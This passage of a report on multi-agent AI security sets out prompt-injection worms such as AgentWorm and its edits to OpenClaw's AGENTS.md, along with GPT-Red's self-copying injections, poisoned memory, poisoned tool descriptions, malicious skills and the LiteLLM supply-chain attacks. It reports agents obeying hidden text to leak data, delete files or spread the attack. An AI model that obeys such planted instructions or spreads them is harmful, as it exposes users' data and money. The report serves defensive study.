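To see whether an attacker could get around the warning, the researchers evolved each action virus again, using Haiku agents that had received it. The model that wrote the variations could read the full record of earlier failures. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no virus had spread beyond the first agent it infected. One version of the cryptocurrency advertisement, with much subtler wording about passing it on, infected that first agent about 5% of the time. Occasionally a warned agent carried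 out the action but refused to spread the virus, so the warning is better at stopping an epidemic than at protecting each agent.

The warning worked because a virus in these experiments died out unless it contained plain directions to spread it, which are what the warning describes. A virus that spread without them might get past the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which agents picked up one another's preferences for certain animals from conversations that seemed to be about something else. The adaptive test also used only one target model and one method of evolution, and a skilled attacker would start from known jailbreaks.

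The researchers also looked for real outbreaks in 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents. After removing a spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts that tried to start something like a mind virus. In the most prominent case, seven coordinated accounts produced most of the traffic. A few other agents reposted the message, but they stopped when the seven did. An invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, perhaps with help from curious humans. The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook, where their evolved viruses failed because unrelated posts diluted them. Only a hybrid that used an ordinary script to overwrite SOUL.md had moderate success.

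The researchers consider mind viruses a real but currently limited risk. Effective ones take a lot of resources to make, often fail on other models, and are easy to warn against. Attackers also often have simpler options, such as flooding a social network with automated posts or taking over the one computer that several agents share. The researchers expect this to change if companies start using many specialized agents, because a self-copying message may then be the only way to reach an agent with valuable permissions. It would also be hard to remove, since if an owner cleaned the agents one at a time, the others would reinfect them.

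### A worm on OpenClaw

That conclusion rests on experiments in which a virus had to persuade agents in order to spread. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a virus that had more ways to infect them. The experiments attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026.

Their worm gets an agent to make two changes to AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. One change runs the payload each time the agent starts. The other is a rule to pass the worm on whenever the agent posts in a shared channel. The worm can arrive by three routes:

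- **Web page:** an infected agent shares a link, and the victim copies a "template" from the page into its rules.
- **Skill package:** an infected agent recommends an add-on from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and the add-on's setup steps change the rules.
- **Direct message:** an infected agent sends the text itself, then asks the victim to paste back its updated file and checks it word by word.

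The researchers combined each route with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched new orders from the attacker's website. They ran every combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the worm, ran the payload after a restart and then passed the worm on. The infected agent could try three times, with up to eight turns of conversation each time.

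The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. It succeeded most often through skill packages (82%), compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded 54% of the time, and further attempts raised the success rate to 78%. In a separate set of 90 trials, no agent removed the worm from its rules in five restarts.

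Rewording limited the worm's spread, just as it had weakened the ideologies. In chains of up to five handovers, the worm averaged 4.8 handovers through skill packages and 4.1 through web pages, because every victim fetched the same original. It averaged only 3.0 through direct messages, because agents retyped the text and it lost some of its authority each time. An attacker may be able to reduce this loss. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents an automated method for writing worms that remain effective after agents summarize or paraphrase them.

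Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak across 40,000 agents. Their model resembles the one above, except that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, so the factor of a half disappears. After they convert β and γ to continuous rates, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/β. That share is 95% to 97%, depending on the model, if owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and 37% to 58% if they clean half. If each infected agent contacts only one other per cycle and owners clean half the infected agents, the outbreak dies out.

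These projections are probably too pessimistic. They use the rate of success within three attempts in a quiet laboratory channel as the chance of infection at every contact, and they assume that all agents run the same model with default settings. The researchers themselves expect slower spread in practice, because the message would be harder to notice in busy channels and people might notice an agent asking others to edit their rules.

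### Why warnings worked less well there

Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of written precautions, published by OpenClaw users, on four of the models. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. Adding an explicit ban on changing configuration files in response to instructions in messages, web pages or skill packages reduced it to 37%.

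Papadopoulos and colleagues found near-total protection, but they tested a different warning on different models. Their warning centered on telling agents to distrust requests to pass something on, which none of the published precautions did. Once a worm is in AGENTS.md, its steps also appear alongside the precaution among the model's own trusted rules. Zhang and colleagues saw models give both equal weight and then follow whichever was more specific, usually the worm. Neither team tried the other's wording, so it is uncertain how much the warning from Papadopoulos and colleagues would help on OpenClaw.

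Controls outside the model gave clearer results. The table shows how often each stage of the infection succeeded.

| Control | Worm saved in the rules | Payload ran | Worm passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting the commands that an agent may run stopped all three payloads. But the agent edits its rules through a separate file tool, so the worm still infected it and spread to other agents, and its owner would see nothing wrong. The sandbox runs every tool in a temporary container and discards the container's files afterward, so the worm never reaches the real AGENTS.md. The sandbox would also discard any rule changes that the owner had asked the agent to make.

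OpenClaw already includes the sandbox, but few people seem to use it. None of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub turned it on, and only three of them restricted commands. People who publish their settings may be less careful than most, so actual use could be higher.

The design of another program, Hermes Agent, gave partial protection. Hermes Agent scans new skills against more than 65 rules and loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After Zhang and colleagues rewrote the payloads to avoid the scanner's patterns, the worm succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for skill packages on OpenClaw with the same model.

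### Training models to resist

Developers can also make the model itself harder to infect. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an internal model built only to attack other models. OpenAI trained it by self-play against a group of defenders. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got the agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

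OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. During that work, in June 2026, it found injections that copied themselves, which it disclosed on September 25. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, OpenAI had given the attacker the extra goal of making the model repeat the injection where others could read it. In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an e-mail about a training session. Hidden text in the e-mail made the agent reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. In another case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. A third attack led an agent through a series of Slack messages that each seemed relevant, until the agent was working for the attacker.

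The e-mail and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. All the attacks took place in simulations, and the published examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting each other, as Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. They are weaker evidence of spread than AgentWorm's chains, but they show that a general search for injections can find self-copying ones when given copying as a goal, and that models from a leading developer were vulnerable.

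Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection in general. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but that rate has since fallen below 10%. On several tests of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, the new model responded correctly more than 97% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in needless refusals.

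None of these figures measures resistance to self-copying. OpenAI has added copying to the goals it trains against and expects later models to resist it better. Even if few attempts succeed, a worm could still cause an outbreak by making many of them. If 3% of attempts succeeded, a carrier that wrote to more than about 33 clean agents before its owner noticed would on average infect more than one. A mail agent can write to that many in an hour. Attackers will also look for methods that the training missed. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection against AI browsers might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

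Training one developer's models also does not protect agents that run on other developers' models. In the random-pair model, if a share v of all agents is immune, the early growth rate falls to β(1 − v)/2 − γ. With the earlier values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, more than 75% of agents would have to be immune before an outbreak died out by itself. The invoice company can choose resistant models for its own agents, but not for its suppliers' agents. It can still restrict what crosses each link. Cross suggests never passing one agent's raw output to another without checking it against a fixed format. A message limited to a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, leaves no room for a worm to copy itself.

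## Attacks on shared memory, tool servers and software

A fixed message format can stop a worm from passing between two agents, but it doesn't protect the components they share. At the invoice company, the mail-reading agent and the payments agent never exchange messages, but both read the same memory store, send requests through the same model gateway, and may run the same software packages. An attacker who changes one of these components reaches both agents, and filtering messages between agents would not stop the attack.

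Stored information can also restore an attacker's influence after the original exchange has ended, which is partly why Yang and colleagues distinguish shared state from direct messages. Shared infrastructure can connect agents that their operator meant to isolate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, this happened with the company's models during internal tests in July 2026.

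### Poisoned memory

An attack on a memory store has three stages, which may be weeks apart. In the first stage, the attacker gets an agent to write a false entry. A fraudster might email the invoice company to say that a supplier now takes urgent payments at a second account, and the mail-reading agent might save this as a note about the supplier.

In the second stage, retrieval, a program usually selects a few entries for each task because a large store won't fit in a model's input. It converts the task and every entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then copies the entries whose numbers are closest to the task's into the input. A false entry has no effect until the program selects it, so the attacker words it to resemble the requests it should affect, for example by naming the supplier and mentioning urgent invoices.

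In the third stage, an agent acts on the entry, which by then looks like part of the company's own records. An entry that also contains instructions for agents to copy it can become a worm, but a false entry can do a lot of damage without spreading.

Dong, Xu and colleagues tested all three stages in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025). Their attacker was an ordinary user who could send requests to an agent but could not edit its memory. The agents handled medical records, online shopping and general questions. They saved past requests along with the reasoning used to answer them, and used them as examples for similar requests.

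In the medical case, the attacker wanted questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asked about the first patient and added a false explanation of why the agent should look up the second. The agent included this step in its reasoning, and the program saved the question and reasoning as an example. The attacker then repeated the request with less and less of the explanation. The agent kept making the switch because it was imitating its own saved examples. Eventually the store held ordinary-looking questions paired with corrupted reasoning. When another user asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved these examples and followed them.

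On average, more than 95% of the attempts to plant a corrupted record succeeded, and about 70% of the attacks then produced the wrong result for the victim. The rates would probably be lower in a busy system. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on medical-record agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, and found it much less effective when the store already contained legitimate records, because these compete with the false ones for the few places in the model's input. The attack might still work on a rare request, such as the first invoice from a new supplier, for which there are few genuine records.

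### Separating memory and recording its origin

The simplest defense is to give each user a separate memory. The attack on the medical agent would then have corrupted only the attacker's own results. Separating memory by task helps too, because notes an agent made while sorting newsletters cannot affect a payment. A program outside the model has to enforce the separation, because an attacker could trick an agent that chooses which memory to open into opening the wrong one.

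If the agents keep separate memories, the company loses some of the benefit of sharing. The payments agent needs the supplier's details that another agent collected, so it would be useless with a wholly private memory. The company could instead keep bank account details in a table that only an ordinary program can change, after the clerk approves the change, and let agents write their other observations in private notes.

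Where agents do share entries, the store should record who wrote each entry, when, and from which source. The payment program could then enforce the rule from the CaMeL example against accounts known only from an e-mail. If investigators later find that an e-mail was fraudulent, they can look up every entry that came from it. The program that saves the entry must add this information itself, because a model that has accepted a false claim may also record a false source for it.

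Provenance doesn't establish that an entry is true. A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox, for example, can send a false account number from the supplier's real address. Scoring entries for trustworthiness is also hard. In the 2026 study of medical agents, a strict threshold could reject every entry, while a loose one missed subtle attacks.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

A malicious tool server can influence an agent that never calls its tools, because its tool descriptions enter the model's input. The person who approves the server may see only a tool's name and a short summary, while the model receives the full description.

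In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions for the model. Its first example was a tool that added two numbers. The description contained instructions to read a configuration file and a private login key from the user's computer and pass them to the tool as an extra input. The agent in the code editor Cursor followed these instructions. The user saw a request to approve an addition, with most of the stolen data out of view.

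A server can also change its descriptions after a user has approved them, which is known as a rug pull. In Invariant Labs' second demonstration, a user had connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a new server offering a fact of the day. After the user approved the new server's harmless description, the server replaced it with instructions about how to use WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. The WhatsApp server worked correctly throughout, and the two servers were connected only by having their descriptions in the same model's input.

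*MCPTox* (2025) measured how often poisoned tool descriptions work, using 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable of 20 models or model settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better. Newer models are much better at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, but this resistance may not extend to tool descriptions, which a model has more reason to trust because it needs them to use the tool.

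A client can detect a rug pull by storing a hash of every tool description and input schema the user has approved. Each time it fetches the tool list, it compares the hashes and withholds any changed tool from the model until someone has reviewed the new text. Reviewers need to see the exact changes, since a busy developer may otherwise approve an update without reading it.

The hash does not cover the server's behavior. In September 2025, Koi Security found that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service, secretly sent a copy of every message to an outside address. The previous 15 versions had been clean, and people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. The attacker did not need to change the tool's description or deceive a model. A company can pin the version of a server that it runs itself, but the operator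 of a remote server can change its code at any time without the client noticing.

Agents with powerful tools are therefore safer if they don't connect to little-known servers. The invoice company's payments agent should connect only to the bank's server. The document converter can stay connected to the mail-reading agent, where a poisoned description could still corrupt an invoice's details but could not directly trigger a transfer.

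### How attackers took over LiteLLM

A malicious software package is more dangerous than a malicious tool description because it runs as code, with all the permissions of its host program. It can do harm even if the agent's model never reads or follows any malicious text. Developers also install many packages they didn't choose, because one package commonly requires others, called dependencies.

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call models from many providers through one interface. Companies often run it as a model gateway like the one in the invoice example, so it can hold the access keys for every provider they use. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalog that developers use to install Python software.

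Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. In late February an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels for Trivy's build component to malicious code.

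LiteLLM's automated build process ran the altered Trivy scanner as a safety check. The scanner searched the build machine's memory, found the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and sent it to the attackers. It then ran the normal scan, so the output looked right. With the token, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

Attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC, with malicious code that ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

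Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for AI models. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The malware also contained code to spread between machines in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed together. It could install a backdoor that checked every 50 minutes for further programs to run. Trend Micro found no confirmed case of the attackers using either the spreading code or the backdoor.

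A mistake by the attackers led to the malware's discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that an MCP plugin in one of the company's code editors had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated, and the company alerted PyPI. When someone reported the malware on LiteLLM's public issue page, hundreds of automated comments flooded the discussion, and the project owner's account closed the issue.

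### Downloads, exposure and confirmed victims

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI also received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when both shorter periods would already have ended.

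PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. FutureSearch counted 46,996, but only over a 46-minute window. Neither figure gives the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day, and a company that keeps its own copy may download it once for hundreds of machines. FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly require LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version.

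Evidence of stolen data emerged in August, when the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack to 2,488 company domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another company, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 exposed organizations, including Nvidia, Samsung and Cisco. But according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, CloudSEK stressed that exposure did not prove that attackers had broken into these organizations. A stolen key may have expired or never been tried.

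Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to train AI models, was the first organization to confirm a breach. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports Mercor's statement that it was one of thousands of companies affected, though Mercor had little means of counting the others. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, about four terabytes according to press reports cited in Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026). As of April 1, neither AstraZeneca nor Databricks had confirmed similar claims about them.

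There is firmer evidence that the group used stolen credentials in its wider campaign. Hartman summarizes an investigation by the cloud security company Wiz, which found that TeamPCP tested stolen keys automatically and, within 24 hours, began exploring the cloud accounts those keys gave access to. Because the investigation covered the whole campaign, it doesn't show how many of the keys came from LiteLLM.

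### Pinning, waiting and signing

Most people who installed the malicious versions had not specified a version, so they got the newest. Developers can prevent this by pinning, which means recording the exact version of each package and a hash of its contents. The installer then rejects anything else. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with its dependencies, was safe in March because those dependencies were pinned.

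A pinned package also keeps any flaws that its maintainers have since fixed, so developers eventually have to update it, and they may do so when the newest release is malicious. PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release, except for urgent security fixes, so that researchers have time to examine it. This works less well if nobody notices the malware during the wait. In March, the discovery depended on a crash on a machine that had installed the new version immediately.

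Maintainers can protect the publishing process. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature replaces the long-lived publishing token with a temporary credential that PyPI gives only to a specified build workflow. LiteLLM adopted it after the March attack. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* also describes a plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. The German trade magazine *IT-Administrator* reports in its article *LiteLLM* that the project also began signing its Docker images and allowed publishing only from an account tied to one office laptop.

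Attackers got through these protections on October 21, 2026. LiteLLM's own statement, *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the attackers took over the release process and published version 1.107.0 with malware that stole credentials. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file containing the key but never canceled the key. In October, someone used the key to enter the tool and take a token that gave control of LiteLLM's code repositories.

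According to IT-Administrator, the attacker used three engineers' accounts. With the first, the attacker switched off a protection and changed the release workflow to fetch code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The attacker approved the release with the second account and deleted the logs with the third. LiteLLM had temporarily widened its publishing rights that week so two engineers could deliver fixes every day.

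The workflow then signed the malicious packages as usual. A signature shows which process produced a package, and the legitimate process produced these while running code it should not have run. The table compares what the main defenses could have done against each attack.

| Defense | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and hash, already pinned | Blocks the malicious versions | Blocks the malicious version |
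| Three-day waiting period | Blocks them, since PyPI removed them within hours | Blocks it, for the same reason |
| Trusted Publishers | Not in use; would have left no long-lived PyPI token to steal | In use, but the attacker controlled the workflow |
| Signature from the release process | Not in use | Valid on the malicious packages |
| Comparing the package with its public source | Reveals the added code | Reveals the added code |

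*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway, recommends comparing packages with their source, as in the table's last row. Its claim that Trusted Publishers eliminate this kind of attack is true only of attacks that rely on a stolen PyPI token, and the October attacker did not need one. That comparison is a stronger check, but few companies could do it by hand for hundreds of dependencies. The guide also suggests a private catalog of approved versions, which lets a company do the comparison once for all its agents.

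The malicious October version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Docker images labeled "latest" also contained the malware, so this time using the official image did not by itself protect users. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. In May, attackers had also compromised version 2.4.6 of the package for Mistral's models, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack advised anyone who had loaded that version to treat every secret on the machine as stolen.

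### Malicious skills

Agents can also install skills, which are instructions for a particular job, sometimes bundled with programs. A skill combines the dangers of a tool description and a software package, because its text enters the model's input and any programs it includes run on the agent's computer.

In February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents, and found 341 malicious ones. Most belonged to a single campaign. They looked like useful add-ons, but their setup instructions included a "prerequisite" that was password-stealing malware. The count does not show how many people installed it.

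Pinning a skill's version and hash protects against later changes, but not against a skill that was malicious when it was published. A scanner can search a skill's programs for known malware, but harmful instructions in ordinary language are harder to recognize, and an attacker can reword them to avoid detection. AgentWorm got past Hermes Agent's scanner this way. A company is safer with a short list of skills that someone has read in full, including any web pages they tell the agent to fetch, though a page's owner can change it after the review.

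### Tokens held for many customers

An attacker may not have to install anything on a company's machines if an outside service already has access to its data. Drift, a sales-website chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, had such access. Customers connected it to the Salesforce accounts where they kept sales and support records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a credential that let it use the account without the customer's password.

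In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen these tokens and used them from August 8 to August 18 to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The customers' only connection to each other was that they used the same service. Salesloft later said that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Salesforce returned the data because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in its own systems.

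The attackers searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords that customers had pasted into support requests. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. Several confirmed that they were affected, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them.

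Salesloft and Salesforce canceled Drift's tokens on August 20. Customers could do little to protect the tokens stored inside Drift, but they could limit how those tokens could be used. Okta, an identity-management company that also used Drift, reported that someone tried to use one of its tokens but failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from listed network addresses.

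### Keeping secrets out of reach

The LiteLLM malware found so many credentials because developers had stored them in files and settings that any program on the machine could read. A safer design keeps them in a vault, a separate service that gives out credentials under fixed rules. At the invoice company, the program that looks up approved invoices for the payments agent could run on a separate machine, get the bank credential from the vault and make the payment itself. The credential would never reach the agent's model, so a prompt injection could not make the model reveal it, and malware on the agent's machine would not find it in a file.

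As long as malware remained on the agent's machine, it could still trigger payments through the program, but only for approved invoices.

When an agent must hold a token itself, Okta recommends making the token short-lived and binding it to a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. If credentials had expired within minutes, much of the March archive would have been useless by August, and LiteLLM's master key would not have worked five months after its exposure. Binding helps only if the thief cannot also copy the private key. The LiteLLM malware collected private keys wherever it found them, so the key should be kept in hardware that can use it without letting it be copied.

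Okta sells a vault of this kind. Like LiteLLM and Drift, a vault is attractive to attackers because it holds many secrets in one place, and a breach of a vault that serves several companies could expose them all. The invoice company can reduce the loss by having the bank accept its token only from one network address and only for payments to approved accounts. An attacker who sends requests from inside the vault provider's systems would pass the address check, but the bank would still refuse payments to unapproved accounts.

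## Errors and overload that spread through connected agents

The bank's list of approved accounts also guards against honest mistakes, as long as the list itself is correct. Suppose a new supplier sends a badly scanned invoice. The mail-reading agent reads the account number as ending in 31, but notes that the last digit might be a 7. The orchestrator's request to the clerk has a single field for the account number, so the orchestrator leaves out the note. The clerk approves the account, the company's program adds it to the list, and the payments agent sends the money to a stranger.

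A misread digit led to a cascading failure at the company, without any attack, because each step built on the previous step's output and left out the uncertainty that came with it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task passes through 20 handoffs, and each has a 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

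A check after every handoff that catches three quarters of the errors cuts the risk per handoff to 0.5% and the risk for the whole task to just under 10%. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agents may misread the same digits. If it catches only half the errors, the risk for the whole task is 18%.

Correlation between the handoffs themselves instead concentrates errors in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, all 20 handoffs go wrong together or not at all, perhaps because every agent's model misreads the same date format. The chance of at least one error is then only 2%, but an affected task contains 20 errors. The average is still 0.4 errors per task, the same as when the handoffs fail independently. Correlated errors are also harder to notice, because the agents all agree. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement can make the evidence look stronger than it is when agents share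 models, context or sources.

This arithmetic covers how often errors start. How far they spread depends on which agents read which outputs and how readily they accept them.

### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modeled the spread of a single false claim. Their model resembles the one for worms, but the agents have fixed connections instead of meeting at random. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

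s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one believing agent convinces a reader in a round, and δ is the chance that a believer drops the claim. Repetition from several agents adds up. If β is 0.4, one believer convinces a reader 40% of the time, and two believers do so 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the time.

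When few agents believe the claim, it spreads if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix that records which agents read which. The spectral radius is 4 for five agents who all read one another, and 2 for five agents in a star, where one central agent exchanges messages with each of the others. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, the claim would spread in the fully connected network and die out in the star.

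The criterion fails for a one-way chain. A chain's spectral radius is zero, so by the criterion a claim can never grow there, but when Xie and colleagues tested a chain with a meaningless codeword, it reached 92% of the agents. A claim can't build up in a chain because there is no loop, but it can still pass down the line once and affect every agent. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic.

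They then tested six frameworks. Agents in LangChain and MetaGPT worked in a chain, those in Crew AI and LangGraph reported to a central manager, and those in AutoGen and Camel all read a shared conversation. To imitate an honest mistake, the researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. The teams included reviewers, but by the end every agent in five of the frameworks relied on the notice, as did 89% of agents in LangChain.

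All the agents in Crew AI and LangGraph came to rely on the notice when the manager received it first, compared with an average of 16% in Crew AI and 10% in LangGraph when an ordinary worker did.

In a second experiment, the false claim arrived as an ordinary message, which the receiving agent could reject. A plain claim almost always failed, except in MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems, where it succeeded 47% of the time. Presenting the same kind of claim as company policy raised the success rate to 85–100% in every framework except Crew AI, where it was 32–52%. Presenting it as an urgent security fix worked about as well. This suggests that the outdated notice spread so easily in part because standing instructions gave it an authority that many honest mistakes lack.

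Xie and colleagues also measured how much wrong material had built up before a correction. It rose from 1.0 rounds for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 rounds for one at step 6. This increase is almost true by definition, since a later correction leaves more time for errors. It means late corrections have more to repair, but it doesn't show that agents resist them more strongly.

### Tracking each claim

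The researchers' defense is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the evidence. After a set number of failed rewrites, the program drops the claim so that the work can continue. It treats all other claims as uncertain. In fast mode, it forwards them with a warning label. In balanced mode, it verifies those from influential agents, such as managers and summarizers, and in strict mode it verifies them all.

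The researchers compared this with three other defenses: asking each agent to review its own output, a message filter called AGrail, and a guard modeled on ControlValve that restricts which agent may act next. The table gives averages over one framework of each shape and three kinds of injected claim.

| Defense | Final output free of the false claim | Output both free of it and usable | Tokens per such output | Seconds per such output |
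|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept out many false claims, but mainly by stopping the work, which would be a poor tradeoff for a company that needs the work finished. Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as fast mode and produces five more good outputs per hundred.

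The defense was weaker in some cases than its averages suggest. In LangGraph, for example, the fast mode kept out only 58% of claims presented as company policy. Verification also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and few companies have one that covers everything their agents discuss. Detecting false claims made little difference unless the program also blocked them. In a test with detection but no blocking, only 3% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2% with no defense.

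### Chains, stars and full networks

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five network shapes. Each network had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, and one agent in each argued for false answers through ten rounds of discussion. The table gives the average accuracy of the other five agents.

| Shape | True-or-false facts, at the start | Facts, after ten rounds | Math problems, after ten rounds |
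|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Fully connected | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Cycle | 93.9% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% | 84.8% |

The results from Yu and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that networks with fewer connections are safer. The fully connected network, which has the most connections, did better than the cycle and the tree on facts and came first on math, where accuracy started at about 87% in every network shape.

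More recently, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite order in *Corrupting Ties*. They had five agents make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then replaced one or more agents' answers with an openly sexist answer and justification, and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions generally changed most in chains and cycles, and less in fully connected networks and in meshes, where each agent read the answers of three of the other four. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, replacing the first answer in a chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions. In the fully connected network, replacing four of the five answers changed only about 12% of later decisions.

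The two experiments probably got different results because the bad influence lasted longer in NetSafe. Its attacker argued in every round, and more connections let it reach more agents. Chataigner and colleagues replaced an answer once and then let the agent respond normally, so agents in a dense network could compare the bad answer with several good ones. The dense networks also decided the final answer by majority vote, while a chain relied on its last agent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which dense connections spread errors quickly but sparse ones make it harder for the group to correct them.

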